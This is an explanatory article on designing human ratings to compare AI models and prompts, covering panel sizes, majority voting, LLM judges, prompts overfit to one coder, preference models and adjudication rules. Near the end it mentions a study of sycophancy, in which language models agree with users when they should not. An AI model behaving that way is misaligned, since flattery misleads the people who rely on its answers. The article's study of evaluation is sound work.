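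Homan and colleagues studied texts, such as social media comments, that people label for toxicity or offensiveness, rather than outputs from competing systems. A model scores well if its labels resemble the people's. Few datasets have enough ratings to test large panels directly, so the researchers fitted probability distributions to real ratings and generated as many artificial ones as they needed. They drew the "better" model's answers from the same distribution as the human ratings, and the "worse" model's from a slightly distorted version of it. Then they asked how many ratings a statistical test needs to distinguish the two models.

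Whether extra ratings per item or extra items helped more depended on the measure. Extra ratings helped more for the mean absolute error, which is the gap between the model's mean answer and the people's mean answer on each item, averaged over all items. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result on this measure required at least 25 ratings per item. Extra items helped more when the measure was the share of items on which one model came closer to the people than the other. If the two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12 in one run and 0.11 and 0.12 in the next, the same model wins the item both times, so measuring the errors more precisely adds little.

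In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical answers, looking for the smallest total number of ratings that could separate the two models. When they scored models by accuracy against the most common human answer, the best design used one or two ratings per item on four of five datasets and 100 on the fifth, which had 12 categories. When they used total variation, which compares the whole spread of answers, the best design used between 40 and 240 ratings per item.

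They also show how often the better model came out ahead in artificial ratings based on a toxicity dataset. Every design in this table uses 2,500 ratings.

| Items | Ratings per item | Better model ahead on accuracy | Better model ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 | 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 250 | 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
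| 25 | 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 250 | 23% | 87% |

Part of the fall in the accuracy column must come from ties, because two models can easily get the same number right out of ten. Total variation, the measure in the other column, is supposed to benefit most from many ratings per item, yet the better model won barely more often with 250 ratings of each of ten comments than with single ratings of 2,500 comments. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain-language account of this work, that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. That advice suits someone who wants to know how opinion divides on each item, but this example gives it little support when the goal is to pick a winner.

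Both of these papers treat ratings of different items as independent, although real raters usually judge many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this assumption. They used DICES, a dataset in which each of 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They ran one simulation that drew new raters for every conversation and another that drew a single panel for all of them.

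The models were harder to tell apart when a single panel rated every conversation than when each conversation had new raters. For mean absolute error, 1,000 ratings were enough in both simulations, but with a single panel the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the highest number tested, so the ratings covered ten conversations instead of 25. For accuracy, the best number stayed at 40, and both simulations needed 5,000 ratings. When the difference between the models was made smaller, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy with new raters, but 50,000 were not enough with a single panel.

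### Ratings per item and people in the study

Much of the conflict comes from using different measures. Riley and colleagues averaged error scores over all the documents, and the support team averages passes over all its questions. In an average, a rater's random mistakes on different items cancel, so each item needs only one rating. Mean absolute error counts a gap in either direction as positive, so noise in an item's ratings looks like a model error. Removing that noise requires more ratings of the same item, because averaging over more items doesn't cancel it.

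The sources of variation differ as well. In the translation data, the choice of documents mattered more than getting a second rating of each one. Raters disagree more about safety and toxicity. The budgets differ less than they seem to, because all these studies compared designs with the same total number of ratings. But a set of labels requires the same number of ratings however many models a team compares, while collecting 500 ratings for each of 16 prompts requires 8,000.

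In the single-panel simulation of DICES, everyone on the panel rates every conversation, so the number of ratings per conversation equals the number of people in the study. Going from 40 ratings per conversation to 100 also means going from 40 people to 100, and it is impossible to tell from the result which increase helped. The other simulation suggests that a greater variety of raters helps even without more ratings. With the same number of ratings, the models were easier to tell apart when different people rated different conversations.

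The study's design is another reason not to take 100 as a target. The competing "models" were built from human ratings. Pandita and colleagues made the better model from a fresh draw of raters and the worse one in the same way, but with some answers changed at random. With small panels, differences between the people standing in for the two models could easily hide the difference the test was meant to detect. The support team doesn't have that problem when the same people judge both prompts' answers.

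The earlier advice to give each rater different questions, with most answers rated only once, therefore still applies to a team that ranks prompts by average pass rate. If the team wants to know what share of customers would accept a particular answer, one rating is useless and five give only a rough estimate.

### Majority votes and rater equivalence

Teams that collect several ratings per answer often reduce them to a majority verdict. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 40 people rate each of 990 chatbot conversations for safety. On about a quarter of the conversations, between 15 and 25 people voted each way. Even at a split of 25 to 15, a random panel of five would reach the minority's verdict about 27% of the time. Some raters might also vote differently on another day. Of the 19 people who took part again four months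 later, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

A larger panel makes the majority label more predictable but doesn't necessarily produce a better score. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied programs that classify items by human standards, such as whether a comment breaks a site's rules. They argue that where people legitimately differ, the program should be scored against each rater separately and the scores averaged. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how often the program matches a randomly chosen person. Scoring against the majority can bias the estimate and reverse the ranking of two programs.

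The same thing can happen when people rate answers directly. Suppose that 70% of customers would accept each of prompt P's 100 answers, while everyone would accept 72 of prompt Q's 100 answers and nobody would accept the rest. A random customer is slightly more likely to accept an answer from Q (72%) than from P (70%). But a majority of three random raters will pass about 78 of P's answers and 72 of Q's, so P wins. A majority of five will pass about 84 of P's. Majority voting counts a narrow win as full approval, which favours a prompt when most people like each of its answers but a sizeable minority doesn't.

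Averaging is not right for every criterion. When raters judge whether an answer states the current refund policy, some of them can be mistaken, and a wrong answer should not get partial credit just because 30% of the panel accepted it. Resnick and colleagues recommend checking such cases against the truth where possible. They show that if the truth is unavailable and all errors are equally harmful, no panel size guarantees the right score, and a panel of three can reverse an order that a single rater gets right.

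They also propose measuring an automatic rater by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgement predicts another person's ratings as well as the automatic rater does. In their example, a classifier that does better than one rater and slightly worse than two has a rater equivalence of 1.96. The support team could describe an LLM judge this way, since "about two raters" is easier to understand than a kappa of 0.55.

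Rater equivalence depends on how the people's ratings are combined, since a poor method makes the people look worse and the judge look better. Like kappa, it does not account for which prompt produced each answer, so a judge with a rater equivalence of two could still favour one prompt's style.

### When a rater would accept either verdict

Raters normally have to pick one option, which is called forced choice, and some disagreement arises because they think several are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. In an alternative called response-set rating, raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

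Suppose 30 of 100 support answers are borderline, and the human raters would accept either a pass or a fail. When forced to choose, they fail all 30. Judge J also considers both verdicts reasonable but passes all 30 when forced to choose. Judge K fails the 30 borderline answers and also wrongly fails 20 clearly good ones. Under forced choice, J agrees with the humans on 70 answers and K on 80, so the team picks K. With response sets, which include every verdict a rater or judge considers reasonable, J matches the humans on all 100 answers and K still makes 20 mistakes.

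Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Standard validation with forced-choice ratings sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. They measured how well each judge performed in its intended use, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many have some property. In an example on the fluency of summaries, a common agreement measure selected a judge whose error in estimating the share of fluent outputs was 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's.

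The 31% is an upper figure, and the human half of the experiment rests partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values for how often a person who picked one option would also have accepted the other. The language models could answer both forced-choice questions and questions that let them accept more than one option. They differed widely in how they decided doubtful cases, and people probably differ too.

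Guerdan and colleagues chose between judges, but how raters treat borderline answers can also affect a choice between prompts. If 30 of a prompt's answers are borderline and only five of its rival's are, raters who pass borderline answers will favour the first prompt by 25 points more than raters who fail them. The simplest remedy is to say in the rubric how to treat these answers, or to add a clearly defined "maybe". Where that isn't possible, collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample may help. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 such items recovered most of the benefit of response sets.

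### From separate systems to versions of one prompt

The stable rankings of search engines and translation systems are less reassuring for prompts, because prompts may be much closer in quality. Among the German translation systems, average error scores ranged from 0.81 for the best to 2.96 for the worst. Three of them, MBR-bleu, MBR-bleurt and MBR-comet, appear from their names to be versions of one method. They scored 1.05, 1.17 and 1.18, a spread of about a sixteenth of the full range. The last few prompts a team is choosing between are probably spaced more like these three than like the whole list.

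As the gap between two prompts narrows, repeated studies quickly become less likely to pick the same winner. Suppose each prompt gets 100 ratings, one verdict has the earlier standard deviation of 40 points, and raters' preferences are ignored. If the prompts truly differ by ten points, two independent studies will pick the same winner about 93% of the time. If they differ by two points, the studies will agree 54% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Reaching 93% again would require 2,500 ratings of each prompt. Homan and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where more similar models needed more ratings.

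The advice about who should rate what carries over to comparing prompts better than the stability figures do. Differences in raters' severity distort the comparison more when the prompts' scores are close, and the spread among HealthBench's physicians was more than three times a two-point gap. The advantage of one rating per item may shrink, because versions of one prompt often produce similar answers, so the team's choice of questions matters less. One rating per item should still be better, as long as new questions are easy to get and the same number of people share the work.

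The other difference is that nobody had tuned the translation systems to the translators who rated them. A translator's taste might help one system and hurt another, but the developers had no chance to design for it. In prompt optimisation, each round keeps the prompts whose outputs the raters liked, so the raters' shared preferences can accumulate in the winner. Resampling the same ratings cannot detect this and may make the result look more reliable, because a prompt that fits the whole panel's taste will win in almost every simulated study.

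The team can check whether the choice of prompt depends on one rater by removing each rater in turn and recalculating the scores. Two raters ranked prompts X and Y in opposite orders, so removing either rater makes the other's preferred prompt win. If the same prompt wins after every removal, no single rater decided the result, but a new group of raters might still prefer a different prompt.

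## Experiments on prompts tuned to one rater's labels

To test directly whether a prompt has adapted to the people who rated it, one can tune one prompt on one rater's labels and another on a second rater's, then score both prompts against both raters. Resampling old ratings cannot show this. The clearest example of such a test comes from CALICO, a web tool for researchers who want a language model to label large amounts of text.

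### Two coders and one codebook

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between people and companion chatbots. Two trained coders, A and B, independently labelled the users' messages with the same codebook, a written guide to the labels and how to apply them. The coders agreed on how intimate the self-disclosure was for only 34.8% of messages. Two people picking at random from three equally common labels would agree on 33%. The coders agreed on the level of disclosure for 67.4% of messages.

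Yuan and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each coder instead of merging the two sets of labels, as many projects would have done. They used 15% of each coder's labelled messages for training, 42% for validation and 43% for a final test. Their optimiser, ReflectAgent, has a language model label the training messages, looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, and adds general rules to the prompt. It undoes a change if accuracy on the validation messages drops noticeably.

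They then scored both intimacy prompts against both coders on the same held-out messages.

| Prompt tuned on | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

Before tuning, the prompt matched A on 52.2% of A's test messages and B on 54.9% of B's. Tuning on A's labels therefore raised agreement with A by about 23 points and seems to have lowered agreement with B by about 14. Tuning on B's labels raised agreement with B by 16 or 17 points and left agreement with A roughly unchanged. These comparisons are rough because the test messages were not exactly the same before and after tuning.

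### Why held-out messages missed the problem

A team that had only coder A's labels would have seen accuracy rise from 52.2% to 75.5% on messages the optimiser had never used. CALICO also checks that no validation or test message appears word for word in the final prompt. Both are sensible precautions against memorised examples and the winner's curse. They cannot detect that a prompt has been fitted to one person, because A also labelled the test messages, and a rule that captures A's habits works as well on those as on the messages used for tuning.

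Changing the language model would also have failed to reveal that much of the improvement was specific to A. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the tuning on A's intimacy labels with four models, agreement with A rose by 21 to 35 points each time. The problem could be detected only by using B's labels.

A prompt that reproduced every one of A's labels would match B's labels as often as A's own labels do, about 35% of the time. The tuned prompt imitated A fairly well and matched B 41.0% of the time, slightly more often than a perfect imitation probably would have. The 41.0% is therefore not a sign that the prompt was bad at following instructions.

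The same arithmetic limits any compromise between the two. Where the coders disagree, a prompt can match at most one of them. If they agree on a share s of the messages, then

agreement with A + agreement with B ≤ 1 + s.

The two coders gave the same label to only 34.8% of items (s = 0.348), so no prompt can average more than about 67% agreement with them. The starting prompt averaged about 54%, the prompt tuned on A's labels 58%, and the prompt tuned on B's labels 61%. Tuning on one coder's labels apparently raised agreement with that coder more than it lowered agreement with the other.

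The result also suggests that the coders were applying different standards of intimacy fairly consistently. Each prompt predicted its own coder's labels on new messages much better than the other coder's. If the coders had understood intimacy in the same way and differed only through careless mistakes, a prompt tuned on A's labels would have captured that shared understanding and done about equally well against B's.

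### How far the CALICO result goes

The crossed test used 35 messages and averaged results over three random splits of the data. An accuracy near 50% on 35 messages has a standard error of about 8 points. When scored against A's labels, the prompt tuned to A did better than the prompt tuned to B by 23.8 points, or about eight messages. Against B's labels, the prompt tuned to B did better by 30.5 points, or about eleven messages. The pattern as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gaps could easily be ten points larger or smaller.

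Yuan and colleagues also chose the intimacy question because the coders disagreed about it so much. On the level of disclosure, a perfect copy of one coder would match the other about twice as often as on intimacy, so there is less room for a prompt to suit only one of them. The evidence from the remaining questions is weaker. On whether a disclosure was a confession, for example, tuning raised agreement with A by 29.4 points and agreement with B by 0.5. Yuan and colleagues read such differences as a sign that the optimiser adapts to whichever labels it is given. B may also have labelled confessions less consistently, in which case no prompt could have matched B well.

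For the support team, the main limit is that these prompts labelled text rather than writing answers for people to rate. A prompt that writes answers can change their length, tone and level of detail, which may give it more ways to please one rater. But a rater who marks answers pass or fail may accept many different answers, whereas only one label can match a coder's. The experiment therefore tests how one rater's labels affect a tuned prompt, but not how people judge the answers a tuned prompt writes. The support team could test this by tuning two prompts, each on a different colleague's ratings, and having both colleagues rate answers from both prompts without knowing which prompt wrote them.

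### Earlier evidence from trained models and single labels

Researchers had found a similar problem years earlier in model training. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of examples written by crowd workers. They trained BERT, an early language model, on examples from some workers and tested it on examples from others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was lower than when the examples were split at random in all five tests on small groups of new workers, by up to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half of the tests.

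Geva and colleagues also tested whether the new workers had simply written harder questions. For each of the most prolific workers, they moved 10% to 30% of that worker's examples from the test data into the training data, which should have made little difference if the questions were just harder. On two of the datasets, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse before because it hadn't seen that person's way of writing. Accuracy barely changed on the third dataset, which had 380 workers and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues recommended using different people for the training and test data. Their workers wrote the text as well as the answers, which gave the model more to learn from than labels alone would, but the recommendation also applies to CALICO's problem.

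*Beware of Unreliable Data in Model Evaluation* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) describes a case in which single ratings reversed a choice between two prompts. The account comes from Cleanlab, a company that was selling software for finding label errors. Google's FLAN-T5 model classified 700 phrases as polite or impolite. Each phrase had one label from a single person and another based on a consensus of several people, and the two differed on about 30% of phrases. Prompt A scored higher on the single ratings, but prompt B scored 4.5 points higher on the consensus labels (p = 0.007).

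Mauck and Mueller show the same reversal in three other types of prompt, with one pair of prompts for each type. But they chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the pairs show that reversals happen but can't be used to estimate how often. Picking a pair from a larger group also makes its p-value hard to interpret.

Random error alone would produce some reversals. The published test statistic implies that prompts A and B classified roughly 130 phrases differently. If 30% of the single ratings were wrong at random, B's expected lead on those ratings would shrink from 4.5 points to 1.8, and A would score higher about 12% of the time. A few dozen comparisons like this one would probably include several reversals. The single ratings may have come from more than one person, so this case is better evidence about noise than about one rater's taste.

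Mauck and Mueller then correct the single ratings with Cleanlab's product, after which all four B prompts score higher. They call the original ratings mislabelled, which is a strong word for a judgement about politeness, because a person who finds a phrase rude when most others don't may still be reporting their own reaction accurately.

### Learning from choices between outputs

Many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents an optimiser that needs only such choices. In each round, it shows a user the outputs of two prompts and records which one the user prefers. A small neural network uses the choices so far to estimate how good each candidate prompt is. The optimiser then pairs the prompt with the highest estimate with one that looks promising but whose quality is still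 uncertain.

The method assumes that each prompt has one hidden quality, or utility, u. The chance that the user prefers prompt 1's output to prompt 2's is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Two prompts with equal utility each win half the time, and a bigger difference in utility makes the choice more predictable. The model treats any inconsistency in the choices as random noise around a single scale of quality, including disagreement between users who want different things.

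Lin and colleagues simulated a single user in their main experiment, so it involved no disagreement between raters. On 30 simple language tasks, they set each prompt's utility to its accuracy on a validation set and drew the user's choices at random, with probabilities given by the formula. Taken literally, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula makes the user choose a perfect prompt over one with zero accuracy only 73% of the time. The simulated user was therefore very inconsistent but had no preferences apart from accuracy. The optimiser found good prompts faster than the alternatives they tried, which is useful evidence about how well it copes with noise, but the experiment did not test the effect of differences between raters.

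When several people answer, the method no longer estimates anybody's utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with mixed preferences and unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard fitting procedure ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others on average.

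Suppose the support team has three prompts, and its customers fall into two groups.

| Share of customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Brisk | Apologetic | Chatty |
| 45% | Apologetic | Chatty | Brisk |

The brisk prompt beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so its average is 55%. The apologetic prompt gets 45% against the brisk one and 100% against the chatty one, so its average is 72.5% and it wins. If the team had never written the chatty prompt, which is nobody's favourite, the brisk prompt would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. With only two prompts, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so a slight preference among 55% of customers outweighs a strong one among the other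 45%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the larger group claimed to like the apologetic prompt least, its average would fall to 45%, and the brisk prompt would win. Raters who know which prompt they want could do this without thinking of it as cheating.

An optimiser like Lin and colleagues' keeps returning to the prompts that look best rather than comparing random pairs. When raters' preferences differ, the result can also depend on which comparisons it requests. The simplest safeguard is to record who made each choice, so the team can fit the model separately for each person and check whether the same prompt ranks first.

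Some newer systems learn from real users' behaviour instead of asking for choices. *SAGE* (2026) analyses users' conversations with a chatbot, writes new prompts, and randomly assigns users to the old prompt or one of the new ones for about 48 hours. It then promotes the prompt that is best at bringing users back the next day. Because so many users are involved, the result doesn't depend on the taste of a small panel. But users may return for reasons other than the quality of the chatbot's answers, and a new prompt can still win partly by luck.

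### Tuning an LLM judge on a few people's labels

A team can also fit a prompt to its raters indirectly, by tuning an LLM judge on their labels and using its scores to choose the prompt. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score how faithfully sentences stated a set of given facts. Four of the researchers scored 540 sentences from 1 to 5, giving each sentence one final label. The team repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring the scores of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to these labels. After finalizing the prompt, they labelled another 108 sentences and tried the same prompt with other models.

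| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning labels | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which seems plausible because they had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek. But all the judges used the same prompt, so if it had been fitted only to the researchers' verdicts on the first 540 sentences, the other judges should have got worse too. More likely, the prompt had been fitted to how DeepSeek handled those particular sentences. Chance may also have contributed, since the fall in DeepSeek's exact agreement with the researchers, from 54.8% to 48.1%, amounts to about seven sentences out of 108.

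The choice of judge would have changed the study's conclusion. The researchers tested whether models write less faithful sentences when given false facts. DeepSeek scored those sentences 0.177 points lower than sentences based on true facts, while Kimi scored them only 0.049 lower. DeepSeek's overall agreement with the human labels gave little sign of this problem, since 81% of its scores on the tuning sample were within one point of the human label. If the two kinds of sentence had come from two competing prompts, the gap between the prompts would have been more than three times as large with DeepSeek as the judge as with Kimi.

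The same small group labelled both samples, so the steady kappas show only that the other judges could follow this group's standard on new sentences, not that other people would share it.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, show how much a rating standard can depend on the rater. Five experts in AI for chemistry scored 30 outputs from ChatInvent, an assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. The experts differed on whether the assistant had used its abilities appropriately for the request, and the number of outputs each marked "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13. Depending on which expert's labels it was tuned on, a judge would learn to find this problem in anywhere from almost none to over 40% of outputs.

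Granqvist and colleagues tuned their judge on the majority vote, which on this question mostly matched the more permissive experts. They gave it examples from 20 of the outputs and tested it on the other 10. Its alignment score, which gives half credit for near misses, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With four scores per output, this small gain equals about five one-step corrections among only 40 scores. Some of the disagreement among the experts also came from individual inconsistency. When five questions came up twice, the experts repeated their own scores 82% of the time.

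### One expert or several

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the evaluation of AI products to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend using a single rater in most small and medium-sized companies. In *Q: How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), they advise these companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality. For automated customer support, they suggest the director of customer service. Other people can contribute opinions, but the expert decides, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. Husain and Shankar think a team that wants five experts to judge one interaction may be building too broad a product. They make exceptions for larger organisations and for products that cover several fields or cultures.

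Using a single rater has several advantages. If one person judges all 16 prompts, that person's severity cancels out when the prompts are compared. A director who knows the refund policy will catch wrong answers that five less informed colleagues might all pass. One person can also revise a rubric in an afternoon when new problems turn up.

Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, calls for 100 to 200 labelled examples of each kind of failure before a team relies on an LLM judge. It warns that a judge can overfit even to examples that never appear in its prompt, because the team keeps revising the judge in response to its results. Like OpenAI's guide, it therefore recommends holding back at least 40% of the labels for a final test. But if the same expert supplied those labels too, a judge can pass the test by matching that expert's personal taste.

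*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a different practice in research projects, where two or more experts label the material independently and then negotiate the correct answer. One expert's labels are therefore treated as provisional when the categories are difficult. CALICO supports this caution. Both of its coders were trained and used the same codebook, but a company that appointed coder A as its expert would have ended up with a very different prompt from one that appointed coder B. Neither company would have seen any disagreement in its data.

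Whether one expert is enough depends on how closely the expert's preferences match those of the product's intended users. In the support team's example, one rater's preferences had a standard deviation of 3 points, which averaging five raters reduces to about 1.3. With the same total number of ratings, a single expert is as good as the panel only if the expert's preferences add no more than about 1.3 points. That may be realistic for someone who reads customer complaints every day, but confirming it requires more than the expert's ratings.

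A team that relies on one expert for speed can still check for a serious mismatch. After the expert chooses a prompt, a second person rates answers from that prompt and the runner-up without knowing which prompt produced each answer. A few dozen questions could reveal a difference as large as CALICO's, but would be far too few to detect a difference of 3 points.

### When one person's taste is the target

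When the rater is also the user, the team wants the prompt to fit that person's labels closely. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a tool that helps people write prompts for filtering social media content. The user labels a few ambiguous comments, reviews the filter's mistakes, and chooses among suggested changes. In a lab experiment, all 16 participants preferred this to a fully automatic optimiser for refining their filters. Ten YouTube creators then used it on comments to their own videos for three weeks. If one creator hides sarcastic comments and another enjoys them, each filter should follow its owner's preferences and be tested against the owner's labels, not other people's. It should be tested against the owner's judgements again a few weeks later because, as Wang and colleagues note, people's preferences change as they see a filter at work.

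People choose models for themselves in a similar way. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, mostly technical users, and 82% said they had tested models informally with their own prompts or tasks. The researchers then simulated this with LLM judges acting as different kinds of programmer. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner, the win rate on the original coding problems was 3%. It rose to 77% after a model rewrote the problems to suit the beginner, but only to 6% after non-personalized rewrites. No real beginners took part in the comparison, so the size of the reversal may not carry over to people.

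The same fit to one rater is a problem for the support team, whose raters represent its customers. A company writing for many people could keep several prompts and choose one for each user.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested this approach on a tutoring chatbot with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs and step-by-step coaching. For each question, the system shows a student answers in two styles and records which one the student prefers. It assumes that students have different hidden preferences, and it uses earlier students' choices to make better first guesses about a new student. The researchers measured how far the answers shown fell short of the best ones for that student. On new students and topics, the system eliminated 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall from showing two styles at random.

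A language model simulated these students too, using descriptions of their preferences. Two of the researchers checked 204 of its choices by judging which answer the described student would prefer. They agreed on only 69.6%, even though both were trying to predict the same student's preference rather than express their own. A support team should likewise expect some disagreement among its raters, even if they are all asked to judge as the same customer would.

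## Adjudication in practice and what it does to the score

When raters disagree about an answer, the team usually wants one label for it. Adjudication is any procedure that turns the conflicting ratings into that label. The choice of procedure can change which prompt scores highest, even after all the ratings have been collected.

### The common procedures

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes most of the methods in use. The simplest is a majority vote or, for scores on a scale, the mean or the median. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a median of 4, so the median doesn't reflect how low the third score is. With three pass/fail verdicts, the median is the same as the majority vote.

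Some teams save work by starting with two raters and asking a third only where the first two disagree. This gives the same labels as a vote of all three, as long as the third rater judges independently.

Discussion takes longer. The raters go through the disputed items together, and a senior person may decide any they can't agree on. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements in the first two stages, and a senior researcher ruled on those they could not settle. In the third stage, three workers voted, and the researcher ruled only on the 152 of 3,600 items where all three chose different labels. Teams can also limit discussion to items with large differences in score. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied chatbots that offer comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for. They scored each response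 from 0 to 3 and discussed it only if their scores differed by two points or more.

A senior expert can also rule without any discussion. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled the questions that two annotators had not agreed on. If the haematologist also declined to answer, the researchers dropped the question. Other teams drop every contested item, assuming that disagreement marks items too hard to label. The last option is to keep all the ratings and either average them or report each rater's separately.

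### One set of ratings, several winners

Suppose three raters on the support team judge the answers that two prompts, S and T, produce for the same ten questions. Rater C dislikes answers that give a link without explaining it, and the other two don't mind them.

| Questions | Prompt S | Prompt T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | All three pass | All three pass |
| 7 and 8 | A and B pass, C fails | All three pass |
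| 9 | A and B pass, C fails | Only C passes |
| 10 | All three fail | All three fail |

A and B each give S nine passes and T eight. C gives S six and T nine. The procedures produce the following results from these ratings.

| Procedure | Prompt S | Prompt T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or a third rater for ties | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | S |
| Mean of all ratings | 80% | 83% | T |
| Pass only if all three raters pass | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | T |
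| Ruling by an expert who sides with A and B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | S |
| Ruling by an expert who sides with C | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | T |
| Drop contested answers | 6 of 7 (86%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | T |
| Drop questions with a contested answer | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | Tie |

The result of a discussion depends on who gives in. S keeps its one-point lead only if C gives in on all four disputed answers. If C persuades the other raters about one answer, the prompts tie, and if C persuades them about two or more, T wins.

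Ten questions are far too few for choosing a prompt, but the same proportions over 1,000 questions would produce the same winners. As with prompts P and Q, majority voting discards the minority's objections, and here that favours S. Starting with two raters could hide the problem completely. If A and B went first, they would agree on all 20 answers, and the team would record perfect agreement without ever asking C.

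*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) proposes a range for cases like this, with every contested answer counted as a fail for the lower bound and as a pass for the upper bound. This puts S between 6 and 9 and T between 8 and 9. The ranges overlap, so the ratings don't settle the choice between S and T, although T has the better worst case.

### A formula in place of a discussion

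In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review 75 "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent uses for medical research. Skills closely resemble prompts, and 22 of the 75 contained no code. Each skill received two scores out of 100 and two recommendations on a four-step scale from rejection to full release. The two scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. The intraclass correlation was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.49.

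Hou and colleagues flagged 48 of the 75 skills for adjudication and resolved them by formula. The consensus score was the mean of the two experts' scores. If the experts' recommendations were one step apart, the stated rule was to take the one closer to the mean score, and if they were further apart, to take the stricter one. All 12 rejected skills were among the 48, so nearly every rejection depended on the formula rather than on agreement between the experts. If the rule had been to always take the more lenient recommendation, almost no skills would have been rejected.

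All 15 skills for academic writing needed adjudication, but only one of the 15 for designing studies did. This suggests a problem with how the experts understood the criteria for writing, and Hou and colleagues say the rubric needs worked examples of each level. The experts had no calibration session beforehand, and "Expert 1" was actually two people who had divided the skills between them. Averaging the experts' scores gives every writing skill a final number but doesn't fix the cause of the disagreement. It also hides the size of the disagreement, since a mean of 65 can come from 64 and 66 or from 40 and 90.

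Pooling the scores also made the automated auditor that Hou and colleagues were testing look better. Its intraclass correlation with the consensus was 0.45, compared with 0.30 between the two experts. He and colleagues found that a pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's label. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two at 0.30 would correlate at about 0.37 with their mean, so averaging explains nearly half of the auditor's lead. The auditor's interval, from 0.25 to 0.61, is easily wide enough to account for the rest. On the recommendations, the auditor agreed with the consensus slightly less than the experts agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.22 and 0.27).

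Majority votes have a similar effect. Nakamura and colleagues each labelled the same texts from 14 political science studies, 100 texts per study, and compared their labels with those of 13 language models. When they replaced their individual labels with the majority label, the models' agreement with people rose by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, although the models' answers had not changed. Nakamura and colleagues point out that higher agreement does not mean the labels are more accurate, because a vote can overrule a defensible minority reading.

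### Agreement after a discussion

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users when they should not. To check an LLM judge, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses independently, discussed the conflicts, and finalised their labels. Anyone still unconvinced could keep a dissenting label. Pairs of researchers agreed on 91% to 97% of the final labels.

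Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure independent reliability. Discussion raises agreement whether or not it improves the labels. If two raters agree on 80% of answers and settle half of their disputes by tossing a coin, their agreement rises to 90%.

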